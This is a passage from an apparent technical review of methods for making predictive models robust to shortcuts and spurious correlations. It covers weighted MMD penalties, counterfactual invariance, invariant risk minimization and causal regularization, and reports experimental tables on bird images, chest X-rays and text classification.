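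The same theory indicates how much the penalty can help. In a linear model, the penalty limits the weight on the direction in which the average input differs between V = 0 and V = 1. Let b be the largest size of the input's component in that direction and r the largest size of the rest of the input. With n examples, an upper bound on overfitting is proportional to √(r² + b²)/√n without the penalty and to r/√n when the penalty is perfectly enforced. If b = r, perfect enforcement improves the bound as much as doubling the data would. Actual errors may differ from these bounds, but the bounds suggest that the penalty is most useful when the shortcut is conspicuous, such as a background that fills most of the image.

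Makar and colleagues also show that if the MMD under P° is at most τ, the risk on any target distribution exceeds the risk under P° by less than 2τ. This result assumes that the representation determines the outcome exactly. The assumption fails in the cow example, where body shape predicts the wrong label 20% of the time, and it rarely holds for a diagnosis.

### Choosing the settings

The developer must still choose α and the kernel width. Ordinary cross-validation, which keeps the settings that predict best on held-out data, is risky here because the held-out data contain the same shortcut. The MMD can also overfit, so that it is near zero on the training data but large elsewhere.

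Makar and colleagues therefore first calculate the weighted MMD for each setting on five held-out parts of the data and discard the setting if a t-test finds that the average differs from zero (p < 0.05). They then choose the remaining setting that predicts best. However, a model that passes the test may still depend on V, because the test may have too little power to detect the dependence when there is little held-out data.

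### Birds and chest X-rays

In the main experiment, Makar and colleagues cut gulls and warblers out of photographs and placed them on water or land. In training, the background matched the bird 90% of the time, and they flipped 1% of the labels to add noise. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, in 20 simulations with different splits and combinations, and tested each model on data sets in which the background matched the bird at different rates.

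The full method had the highest AUC, and its lead was largest on the test sets that differed most from the training data. Of the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting alone did best. In ablations, the weighted penalty contributed most, and the two-step selection added further robustness. Training with the unweighted penalty and selecting with unweighted measures gave a fairly stable but inaccurate model, as the theory predicts.

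In a second version, background and bird were unrelated in training. All the models were then robust, and those with the penalty still had the highest AUC, which supports the claim that the penalty makes better use of limited data. But this advantage depended on clean labels for V. The researchers had picked out about 500 clear backgrounds by hand, because many of the original "water" pictures showed mostly trees. With the original pictures, no method was clearly best in this version, although the results for correlated training data largely held.

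They also trained models to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, with sex as V. By leaving out many women without pneumonia, they made sex match the diagnosis 90% of the time in training. In the shifted test data, sex and diagnosis were unrelated. The scores are averages over five simulations:

| Training method | No shift | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and penalty | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Weights only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
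| Penalty only | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Separate penalties for the ill and the healthy, no weights | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Neither | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The combination did best after the shift, but its score still fell by 0.10, so it was not risk-invariant in practice. The ordinary network in the last row is a weak baseline. It should have an advantage when nothing shifts, because it can use the shortcut, yet it scored lowest there and its results varied widely between simulations. The combination's advantage of 0.06 over weights alone after the shift is more informative.

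### Which independence should training enforce?

The separate penalties in the table come from Veitch and colleagues, who define invariance for single predictions. Let X(v) be the input that would have arisen if V had been v and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if f(X(v)) = f(X(v')) for all v and v'. For example, moving a cow from grass to sand should not change the prediction.

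Ordinary data never contain both versions of the same case, so developers can't check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues derive an independence that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy and that developers can check in ordinary data. Such a predictor uses only the part of X that V does not influence, again called A. How A and V are related depends on the graph.

In anti-causal prediction with a confounder U, the path V ← U → Y → A makes A and V dependent, but conditioning on Y blocks it. An invariant predictor's output is therefore independent of V among cases with the same outcome.

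For causal prediction, Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting from the text of a product review (X) whether readers will vote it helpful (Y), with the reviewer's sentiment as V. The path between A and V is now A → Y ← U → V. Y is a collider on this path, so A and V are independent, and conditioning on Y would make them dependent. If selection rather than the confounder U links Y and V, the path is A → Y → S ← V, where S records whether a case entered the data. The data contain only selected cases, which opens the path at S, and conditioning on Y closes it.

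| Direction of prediction | Source of the link between V and Y | What an invariant predictor satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Confounding or selection | f(X) independent of V given Y |
| Causal | Confounding only | f(X) independent of V |
| Causal | Selection only, if the link is purely spurious | f(X) independent of V given Y |

"Purely spurious" means that once A and V are known, the rest of X carries no more information about Y. When V is a protected attribute such as sex, fairness researchers call independence from V "demographic parity" and independence from V given Y "equalized odds".

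Enforcing the wrong condition can do harm. The cow example is anti-causal, so on the unweighted data the prediction should be independent of the background given Y. The predictor that follows body shape satisfies this condition because it labels 80% of cows as cows on either background. If a developer instead required the share of images labeled "cow" to be the same on grass and on sand, the best classifier would get only 57% of the training images right, since 90% of the animals on grass are cows. To equalize the shares, it has to label some cow-shaped animals on grass as camels, or some camel-shaped ones on sand as cows. It therefore treats grass as evidence for a camel, and its accuracy rises to 83% after the shift.

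Makar and colleagues can use the simpler condition because their weights first make V and Y independent, and both conditions hold in P°. They argue that the simpler condition is also easier to estimate, because networks train on small batches and the conditional penalty has to split each batch by outcome as well as by V. If 10% of patients are ill, a batch of 16 has only one or two ill patients to compare across the V groups. In their tests, the conditional penalty did worse than the weighted one, particularly with small batches.

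### Tests on text

Veitch and colleagues compared penalties by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, on Amazon clothing reviews. In one experiment, on an anti-causal task, they altered the words "the" and "a" to reveal an artificial V, then switched the alteration to see whether predictions changed. The lowest share of predicted labels that changed was 1.4% with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the marginal penalty, which enforces plain independence. Strong marginal penalties also sharply reduced accuracy.

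They then used real sentiment as V and varied its link to the outcome. Models without a penalty lost accuracy steeply as the link reversed, and in the causal task they ended below chance. In each task, the penalty that matched the graph gave the best accuracy under shift, but it made models somewhat less accurate on data like the training data. When the researchers swapped positive and negative adjectives in the anti-causal task, predictions were more sensitive to the swap with the marginal penalty than with no penalty.

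Another test used sentence pairs that annotators had written to contradict each other, agree or be neutral. Contradictions often contain a negation such as "not", so V recorded whether a pair contained one. The conditional penalty considerably raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy in the combination of outcome and covariate where the model does worst), but the marginal penalty did not.

A predictor can satisfy the independence condition without being counterfactually invariant, because the condition applies to groups of cases, not to each case. Suppose half of all images carry a watermark at random, and a classifier answers "cow" when an image has both grass and a watermark, or neither. It answers "cow" for half of the images on each background, whatever the animal, so its output is independent of V. Yet changing the background would reverse every answer. Training for accuracy would not produce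 this classifier, since it ignores the animal.

### When invariance carries over to a new population

Veitch and colleagues also prove a theorem about shift. It applies to target distributions that share the source's causal graph and its P(Y), and that differ only in how common the values of the confounder are or in how cases enter the data. Among all counterfactually invariant predictors, the one with the lowest risk in training then also has the lowest risk on the target. The theorem holds for squared error and cross-entropy, and it needs one of three conditions:

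- Prediction is anti-causal.
- Prediction is causal, the link comes only from selection, and it is purely spurious.
- Prediction is causal, the link comes only from confounding, it is purely spurious, and A and the confounder contribute to Y additively: Y = g(A) + g̃(U) + noise.

Without the additive form, U might change how A affects Y. If detailed reviews were helpful for books but not for shoes, a model trained mostly on book reviews would learn the wrong relationship for a shoe store, even if it ignored sentiment completely.

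The theorem compares invariant predictors only with one another, so it does not promise that the winner is accurate. Its proof for the anti-causal case rests on a simple fact, which *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from shifting mixtures of sources, sets out explicitly. If f(X) is independent of V given Y, the risk is

R(f) = Σ_y P(y) · (average loss among cases with outcome y)

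The averages do not depend on how V and Y are linked, so the risk stays the same however that link changes. But the risk can still change if P(y) changes, because the formula contains P(y).

### Why the guarantee fails when V causes the outcome

In the causal family, P(Y) does change. Blaas and colleagues conclude that the method of Makar and colleagues loses its guarantee there, and in their simulations it sometimes performed better and sometimes worse than a model that left V out.

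In the screening example, 10% of young patients and 50% of old patients at the hospital are ill, or 18% overall. The weights remove the difference between age groups as if it were a shortcut. Ill old patients get a weight of 0.36 and ill young patients get 1.8, so 18% of each age group is ill in the weighted data. A model trained with these weights alone would estimate the risk of illness after a positive test at 56%, but the true risk at the clinic is 73%.

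The penalty makes the predictions worse. Even in the weighted data, 41% of old patients test positive, against 23% of young patients, because the test gives old patients more false positives. Any prediction that depends on the test therefore has a different distribution in the two age groups. A strict penalty forces the model to predict the same 18% risk for everyone, although 42% of patients at the clinic are ill.

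This test is arguably a poor candidate because age affects all of it. Suppose instead that the test detected 80% of cases and had a 10% false positive rate at every age. It would satisfy the independence condition, and the invariant predictor could use it in full, but the predictor would still be tuned to a prevalence of 0.18. After a positive result, the predictor would estimate a 64% risk, but the true risk at the clinic would be 85%. After a negative result, it would estimate 4.7%, but the true risk would be 13.9%.

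With such a test, the developer could fix the estimates by learning the clinic's prevalence and applying a label shift correction. But the corrected model would still assign a risk of 85% to every patient with a positive result, although the risk is 47% for young patients and 89% for old ones. A model that takes age as an input gives the two groups different risks and needs no correction.

### Several shortcuts at once

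Real data sets record many covariates, and some have more than two values. For a single covariate with m categories, Makar and colleagues suggest comparing each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs of groups. *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal* (Zheng and Makar, 2022) allows any number of covariates of any type.

Zheng and Makar first work out which covariates matter. Their example is diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. Camera quality affects the photograph, so a model can use it as a shortcut. High sugar intake can cause the disease but probably leaves no separate trace in the photograph, in which case a model can't use it as a shortcut. They prove that it is enough to break the link between Y and the covariates that directly affect X. Including the other covariates makes the weights less stable and requires overlap for many more combinations.

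To find the relevant covariates, Zheng and Makar first discard each one that is independent of Y given the others. From the rest, they keep those on which X still depends given Y and the other covariates. Conditional independence tests have little power when X is an image with thousands of pixels, so Zheng and Makar train a network on half of the data to predict the covariates from the image, and run the tests on its predictions for the other half.

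The formula for the weights is also impractical with many covariates, because most combinations are rare. Permutation weighting replaces it. This method shuffles the outcomes, which breaks every link between Y and the covariates, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled examples from original ones. The weight of a combination is the odds that it comes from the shuffled data. In the penalty, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion replaces the MMD. This criterion is a kernel measure of dependence that works for continuous variables and for several variables together.

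An experiment on the selection step used bird images with 12 covariates. Two were shortcuts, the background and a black patch that imitated a camera fault. The other ten affected the outcome but not the image. The procedure picked the right two in all 10 simulations, while tests on the raw images found both in only one. The full method also had the highest AUC when both shortcuts' links to the outcome reversed.

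The results on retinal photographs were less convincing. The outcome had five grades of severity, and a black patch matched the absence of disease 90% of the time in training:

| Training method | Like the training data | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Weights only | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Weights and penalty | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The advantage under the reversed link, which Zheng and Makar describe as large, is 0.03, and the standard error of the 0.72 is 0.026. All three models lost about 0.2 or more when the link reversed, so the method left most of the model's reliance on the shortcut in place.

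Both steps also assume that someone recorded the shortcuts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) relaxes this assumption by applying permutation weighting to estimated labels. It studies models that first predict concepts a person can understand and then base their answer on those concepts.

### Later work with recorded labels

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, a benchmark from February 2026, tests a similar combination more broadly, with rebalancing in place of weights. Rebalancing repeats training examples that have rare combinations of disease and covariate. The models split their features into one part that predicts the disease and another that predicts the covariate, and a penalty discourages dependence between the two. The covariate matched the disease in 95% of training images, and the hardest test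 reversed this link. The table gives the AUC in that test for two tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays, with sex as the covariate, and detecting deposits under the retina on eye scans, with an artificial image filter as the covariate.

| Training method | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing only | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation penalty only | 0.49 | 0.88 |
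| Distance correlation penalty and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information penalty only | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence. On the chest X-rays, the distance correlation penalty did almost nothing until the researchers also rebalanced the data. This fits the theory of Makar and colleagues, since features that predict two correlated labels can hardly be independent. But that argument does not explain why the mutual information penalty worked well without rebalancing. Rebalancing, the simplest method, achieved nearly all of the improvement on the chest X-rays.

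Rebalancing alone did not remove the covariate from the features, however. On chest X-rays in which sex and disease were unrelated, a simple classifier predicted a patient's sex from the disease features with 85% accuracy after ordinary training, 67% after rebalancing, and 54% after rebalancing with the distance correlation penalty, where chance is 50%. On images of handwritten digits, with stroke thickness (thin or thick) as the covariate, none of the methods helped much until the link between thickness and label exceeded 85%. At 98%, the best method raised the AUC by 0.25 to 0.30.

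Combinations of label and shortcut that are missing from the training data remain difficult. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) penalizes a network's features directly and reports a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, a widely used set of composite bird images. When a group was absent from the training data, the method did better than the other methods, but its worst-group accuracy was only 59.6%.

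Weighting also seems to help less when the outcome is a number instead of a category. In one set of tests in *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026), the overall error was 0.33 with ordinary training and 0.34 with reweighting. Reweighting lowered the average error from 0.34 to 0.30 where training examples were few and from 0.59 to 0.53 where there were none, but raised it from 0.20 to 0.33 where they were plentiful.

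Wrong outcome labels are a particular problem for weighting, because a mislabeled image looks like an exception to the shortcut. If annotators mislabeled 10% of the 1,000 cow and camel images at random, 180 images would seem to break the pattern, but half of them would be errors. The weights would magnify these errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) addresses this with a method that weights the training data using group labels from only a validation set. It reports much better results than earlier methods when outcome labels are noisy, including when the errors are concentrated in particular groups.

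## Can several training environments reveal a shortcut that nobody labelled?

The weights and penalties in the previous section require a shortcut label for every training example. Developers often lack these labels, but they usually know which hospital, country or year each example came from. A feature may be a shortcut if its link to the outcome is stronger in one of these environments than in another.

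*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of cows and camels photographed in two countries. Suppose the background matches the animal in 80% of the pictures from the first country and 90% of those from the second, while body shape is right 80% of the time in both. Developers normally shuffle all their data together, so the background matches 85% of the time on average and looks like the better clue. If the developer keeps the two sets apart, they can see that grass means an 80% chance of a cow in one country and 90% in the other, while a cow-like shape means an 80% chance in both.

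### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use such differences to search for the causes of an outcome. They assume that for some set of inputs S*, the outcome follows the same rule in every environment:

Y = g(inputs in S*, noise)

The function g and the noise distribution are the same in every environment, and the noise is independent of the inputs in S*. The direct causes of Y meet this condition if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y and no hidden confounder affects Y.

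Their method, invariant causal prediction, tests every subset of the inputs. It rejects a subset if the relation between those inputs and Y differs between environments, then reports the inputs that all the remaining subsets have in common. Consider again the toy model in which X causes Y and Y causes V, with Y = X + noise and V = Y + I + noise. Suppose that X has a variance of 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and that the intervention I is zero in the first and has a variance of 3 in the second. Regression then gives these results:

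| Inputs | First environment | Second environment | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Variance of Y is 2 | Variance of Y is 3 | No |
| X | Weight 1 | Weight 1 | Yes |
| V | Weight 0.67 | Weight 0.43 | No |
| X and V | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | No |

The method reports only inputs that belong to every surviving set. Only the set containing X alone survives, so the method reports X as a cause. If each test wrongly rejects a true set at most 5% of the time, S* survives with a probability of at least 95%, and whenever it survives, all the reported inputs belong to it.

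The developer doesn't need to know what differs between the environments, or which variable is the shortcut. But the method reports nothing if the empty set survives, which always happens when there is only one environment. It also happens in the cow example if half the animals in each country are cows, because the overall rate of cows is then the same everywhere. The number of subsets to test doubles with each extra input, reaching about a million for 20 inputs, and testing sets of individual pixels would make little sense.

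### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that could learn stable features from raw inputs. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. With R^e for the average loss in environment e, the objective has two levels:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ)

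subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

For the usual losses, the constraint requires that the same feature value have the same expected outcome in every environment. A representation of body shape satisfies this. If a representation contains the background, the two countries need different classifiers, which violates the constraint.

Each constraint is a minimization problem of its own, which makes the objective hard to solve. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the prediction directly and multiplies it by a dummy number w, fixed at 1:

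minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R^e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

If the slope is zero, making all the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment. The penalty is therefore large when the level of confidence that minimizes the loss differs between environments.

In the cow example, a model that uses only the background learns from the pooled data to be 85% confident. This is too confident for the first country and not confident enough for the second, so the slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A model that uses only body shape has a slope of zero in both countries, but its total loss is higher, at 1.00 compared with 0.85. IRMv1 therefore selects body shape over background only if λ is greater than about 10. If the background matched the animal in 84% and 86% of pictures instead, the penalty would be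 25 times smaller and λ would have to exceed about 260.

IRM assumes that the shortcut's link to the outcome varies between the training environments while some useful relation stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments to differ in almost any way, as long as the expected value of Y given its direct causes stays the same. The noise in Y may also vary within limits, although this variation would break invariant causal prediction. They prove that an invariance found in training carries over to all such environments, but only for linear models and only when there are enough training environments that differ sufficiently. If the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r, the theorem requires roughly d − r + d/r environments, or 7 for d = 10 and r = 5. In practice, they found that two were often enough.

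Risk extrapolation (V-REx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a simpler signal. It penalizes the variance of the loss between environments. The background model has a loss of 0.51 in the first country and 0.34 in the second, while the body-shape model has a loss of 0.50 in both. V-REx therefore also favors the body-shape model if the penalty is strong enough.

### Nine experiments on text

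Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested in November 2026 whether IRM's success depends on how a shortcut arises. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** The label determines a word that the researchers insert throughout the text, such as "moon" or "sun". The word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
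- **Confounding:** A hidden variable U affects the label, and the inserted word is a noisy copy of U. The copy was wrong 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other, but U's effect on the label was the same in both.
- **Selection bias:** The researchers inserted nothing but chose which texts to include. For example, 70% or 90% of the selected book reviews were either helpful and positive or unhelpful and negative.

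They applied each to three datasets: Amazon book reviews (helpful or not), AG News articles (four topics) and IMDB film descriptions (thriller or romance). They treated the first two tasks as causal and the third as anti-causal. Each shortcut reversed completely at test time.

A small pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into 768 numbers. The researchers froze it and trained only a linear layer on top, so the comparison isolates the training objective. The table compares IRM with ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM). It gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs:

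| Shortcut and data | ERM, no shift | IRM, no shift | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-generated, Amazon | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| Label-generated, AG News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| Label-generated, IMDB | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Confounding, Amazon | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Confounding, AG News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| Confounding, IMDB | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
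| Selection, Amazon | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection, AG News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection, IMDB | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM did better in all nine cases after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, and worse in all nine without a shift, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. If deployment data mixed reversed and unshifted data, IRM would do better overall once the reversed share passed a threshold of between 4% and 36%, depending on the case.

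The next experiment varied the gap in the shortcut's strength between the two training environments while keeping its average strength fixed. With no gap, IRM has no instability to detect, so it reduces to ERM. Even a small gap helped, and accuracy after the reversal tended to rise as the gap widened.

They also varied the share of wrong training labels, which makes the text's real content less reliable but leaves the shortcut as strong as before. On book reviews with a label-generated shortcut, raising this share from zero to 25% lowered ERM's accuracy after the reversal from 41% to 6%, while IRM's stayed at about 67%. But on news articles with no wrong labels, ERM reached 81% and IRM 73% at the penalty weight used in the main experiments. IRM's advantage in the main label-generated experiments is partly due to the researchers' choice to make 20% of the labels wrong, which they did to stop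 the real content from dominating.

The confounding results are the least reliable. While searching for a good penalty weight, the researchers compared ERM with four versions of IRM at four noise levels on each dataset. Under confounding, ERM beat all four versions in all 12 comparisons, although the paper states that every version of IRM consistently outperformed ERM. On news articles without added noise, for instance, ERM reached 87.5% and the best version of IRM reached 84.5%. The paper doesn't explain why these figures differ from the main results.

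### Biographies and actors' names

Two further experiments used less artificial shortcuts. Bias in Bios is a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled with a profession and a gender. Grunenwald and colleagues trained models to distinguish pairs of professions, one more common among men and one among women. They resampled the data so that gender matched this pattern in 99% of biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. They also made 25% of the training labels wrong.

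Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy after the reversal from 43.35% to 78.78%. The gain was larger for the five pairs with the most similar biographies (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five with the least similar (58.4% to 85.3%). Gender is a more useful shortcut when the rest of the text is less informative about the profession. For the most similar pair, attorney and paralegal, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

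The other experiment inserted actors' names into 5% of film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name always appeared in positive reviews in one environment and did so 85% of the time in the other, and Adam Sandler's was tied to negative reviews in the same way. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost when a review contained the misleading name:

| Training | Test accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
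|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A stronger penalty made the model less sensitive to the names on average but also less accurate. At λ = 100, the model still lost 14.8 points on negative reviews, but the average loss was only 4.9 points because it became better at recognizing positive reviews when they contained Sandler's name. The penalty had reversed part of the shortcut instead of removing it. The names probably already carried associations from DistilBERT's pretraining, so one penalty weight did not suit both names. The best weight also rose with the frequency of the shortcut, from 10 when names appeared in 5% of reviews to 25 or 50 when they appeared in 25%.

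### How far do these results carry?

Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments to expose a known shortcut. Real hospitals or websites may differ in many ways without differing in the strength of the shortcut. The paper cites two earlier tests that suggest this distinction matters. IRM showed no consistent advantage on the WILDS benchmark of natural shifts (2021). A 2021 study of sentence pairs found little benefit when the environments were natural genres of text, but more when the researchers designed them around a known bias.

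The complete reversal also favors IRM, because it does the most damage to a model that uses the shortcut. If the shortcut only weakened, ERM would lose less accuracy, while IRM would still ignore the information in the shortcut. The researchers compared IRM only with ERM, although they knew the shortcut in every example and could also have tried weighting or training for the worst group. The experiments show that IRM can beat ERM, but not that it is the best way to handle such data.

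Other comparisons are less favorable to IRM. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) tested it on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Arjovsky and colleagues designed for IRM. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. The color matches the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. IRM's accuracy was 21.3% and ERM's was 27.2%, though both varied by more than 11 points between runs. On three sets of natural images, the two methods were within half a point of each other on average.

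Behnam and Wang attribute the Colored MNIST result to the wrong kind of invariance. IRM requires the outcome to be independent of the environment given the features, whereas for anti-causal data the features should be independent of the environment given the outcome. But if the classes are equally common in every environment, features that meet the second condition also meet the first, so this can't be the whole explanation. The penalty may also have been too weak. Behnam and Wang tried values of λ from 0.5 to 5, while Grunenwald and colleagues used 100 in their main experiments. In the cow example, which has the same 80% and 90% match rates, λ has to exceed 10.

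Both papers also chose the penalty weight using accuracy on the shifted test environment, which a developer would not have before deployment. Developers could instead set aside one of their training environments to choose the weight, as Arjovsky and colleagues did in a simulation. This works only if that environment differs enough from the others to reveal a penalty that is too weak.

### When is there nothing to find?

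IRM can't help if the training environments are identical, because every predictor then looks equally stable. Splitting one dataset at random produces this problem, since both halves have the same distribution.

It also fails if the relation it should preserve changes across environments. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the effect of the hidden confounder U on the label Y fixed and varied only how faithfully the inserted word copied U. If that effect changes, there may be no stable relation left. Even if it stays fixed, a change in how common U is can alter what the observed features imply about Y.

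In anti-causal prediction, a change in class proportions alone can make IRM penalize a predictor that works equally well in every environment. The previous section described a test that is equally accurate at every age. A positive result on that test means a 64% risk at the hospital but 85% at the clinic, where more patients are ill. IRM would therefore penalize the test if a developer used both sites as training environments without recording age. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the classes balanced in every environment.

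If disease rates differ only because of a change in age, giving the model age as an input restores a stable relation between its inputs and disease. Ordinary training can also learn that relation, so IRM offers no obvious advantage in the causal family.

### Early criticisms and replies

Theorists began to question IRM soon after its publication. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) cites a 2020 result by Rosenfeld and colleagues that IRMv1's guarantee requires more training environments than spurious features. The 2021 paper found that even with that many environments, IRMv1 could reach a penalty near zero and still rely on spurious features if each environment had too few examples. It proposed modifying the method to adapt the model to the training environments in an inner training loop.

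*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) constructs a simple setting with more than one invariant predictor, in which IRM selects one that generalizes worse to new environments than another. This can happen because IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss. The paper also points out that a predictor can be invariant in the full distributions but not in a finite sample from them.

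Later work has also tried to do without environment labels. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, a method that learns weights to divide the data among several environments. The difficulty then lies in learning a division that separates cases where the shortcut is strong from cases where it is weak.

The experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues mostly avoided these problems without solving them, because each had one designed shortcut, tens of thousands of training texts and only a single linear layer to train. A large network, by contrast, could fit every training label with near certainty, whichever features it used. The slope in the IRMv1 penalty would then be close to zero in every environment, and the penalty would no longer distinguish a shortcut from a stable feature.

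### A dial between ordinary and causal regression

A predictor doesn't have to be completely invariant. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, present a linear method from November 2026 that lets developers choose how far to go. It uses two environments and minimizes

½ · [R_1(β) + R_2(β)] + (γ/2) · D(β)

Here β contains the regression weights, and R_1 and R_2 are the squared errors in the two environments. D(β) measures how far β is from β*, the point where a small change in the weights would affect both errors equally. Differences between β and β* count more in directions where the inputs vary more between the environments. At γ = 0 the method is ordinary least squares on the pooled data, and as γ grows the weights approach β*.

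In the toy model with the two environments described earlier, β* gives X a weight of 1 and V a weight of 0, which are the causal weights. For other values of γ, the weight on V is 2/(7 + 3γ). The table shows the squared error if the intervention I is zero at deployment and if it is 4:

| γ | Weight on X | Weight on V | Error at I = 0 | Error at I = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 1.90 |
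| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even for the large shift, γ = 10 does slightly better than the causal weights, because V still carries some information. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the objective equals the largest possible error over a set of new environments, and that this set grows with γ. A developer who expects only moderate shifts can therefore choose a moderate γ.

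The theorem about worst-case error doesn't require a causal model, but β* has a causal meaning only under further conditions. Two quantities must stay the same: the expected outcome given its causes, and the average product of each input and the error left by the causal weights. In one of the paper's simulations, where an intervention acted directly on Y, the method's estimates approached 0.44 and −0.92, although the causal weights were 1 and 0.

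Anchor regression, an older method, has a similar adjustable penalty but uses a recorded variable, called an anchor, to represent the source of the shifts. If the anchor records only which of two environments each case came from, the method penalizes the difference between the two environments' average errors. In the toy model, every variable averages zero in both environments, so the penalty is always zero and the result is ordinary least squares at any setting. Berarducci and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a simulation where the averages differed. Anchor regression imposed only one restriction on two unknown weights, which was not enough to recover the causal weights.

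On real data, the benefit of causal regularization depended on sample size. The researchers predicted the activity of one gene from nine others in human retinal cells, then tested the predictions in 417 environments, each with a new genetic intervention. With 11,485 and 1,120 cells in the two training environments, ordinary least squares had lower error than causal regularization in about 75% of the tests, mostly by a small margin. With only 100 cells in each, least squares had lower error in 22.8% of the tests, and causal regularization avoided some of the largest errors least squares made. The paper doesn't compare causal regularization with ridge regression, a standard remedy for small samples, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from using the environments.

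### When the stable features themselves shift

Even an invariant predictor can have different error rates in different environments. In an earlier example, the best predictor from an ECG and age was wrong for 8% of younger patients and 16% of those over 70, so its error rate was higher at the clinic, which had a larger proportion of older patients. V-REx would penalize this predictor for the difference between environments, although the predictor uses no shortcut.

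Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, address this by comparing losses after weighting each case in one environment by how common its stable features are in the other. In the example, hospital patients over 70 get a weight of 0.70 and younger ones 0.30, while at the clinic the weights are 0.25 and 0.75. The weighted error is then 0.046 at both sites, so the penalty is zero. They prove that a linear model with equal weighted losses ignores the spurious features if there are more environments than spurious dimensions and the environments differ enough.

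The weights depend on the stable features, which are what the method is supposed to find. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between training the predictor and estimating how common its features are in each environment, with no guarantee that this process converges. They tested it on versions of Colored MNIST in which some digits had more wrong labels than others. In the second version, the mix of digits also differed between environments:

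| Method | Unequal label noise | Unequal label noise and digit mix |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

IRM beat ERM here, unlike in Behnam and Wang's test. V-REx lost 9 points and IRM lost 6 because of the change in the digit mix, but weighted risk invariance lost less than 1. As in the other comparisons, the researchers selected models using data from the test environment.

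The differences were much smaller on five real-image datasets from DomainBed, a benchmark for predicting in new environments. Average accuracy was 62.5% for weighted risk invariance, 62.0% for ERM, 61.0% for V-REx and 60.1% for IRM. Most of IRM's deficit relative to ERM came from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 22.7% and ERM scored 33.5%.

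## Does adjusting for a confounder make predictions robust?

The last of the four options is to adjust for V as a confounder. Researchers use this phrase for three different procedures, all of which need V for every training example:

| Procedure | What the developer does | Needs V at deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor adjustment | Trains a model on X and V, then averages its predictions over the overall distribution of V | No |
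| Balancing | Resamples the training data until V and Y are independent | No |
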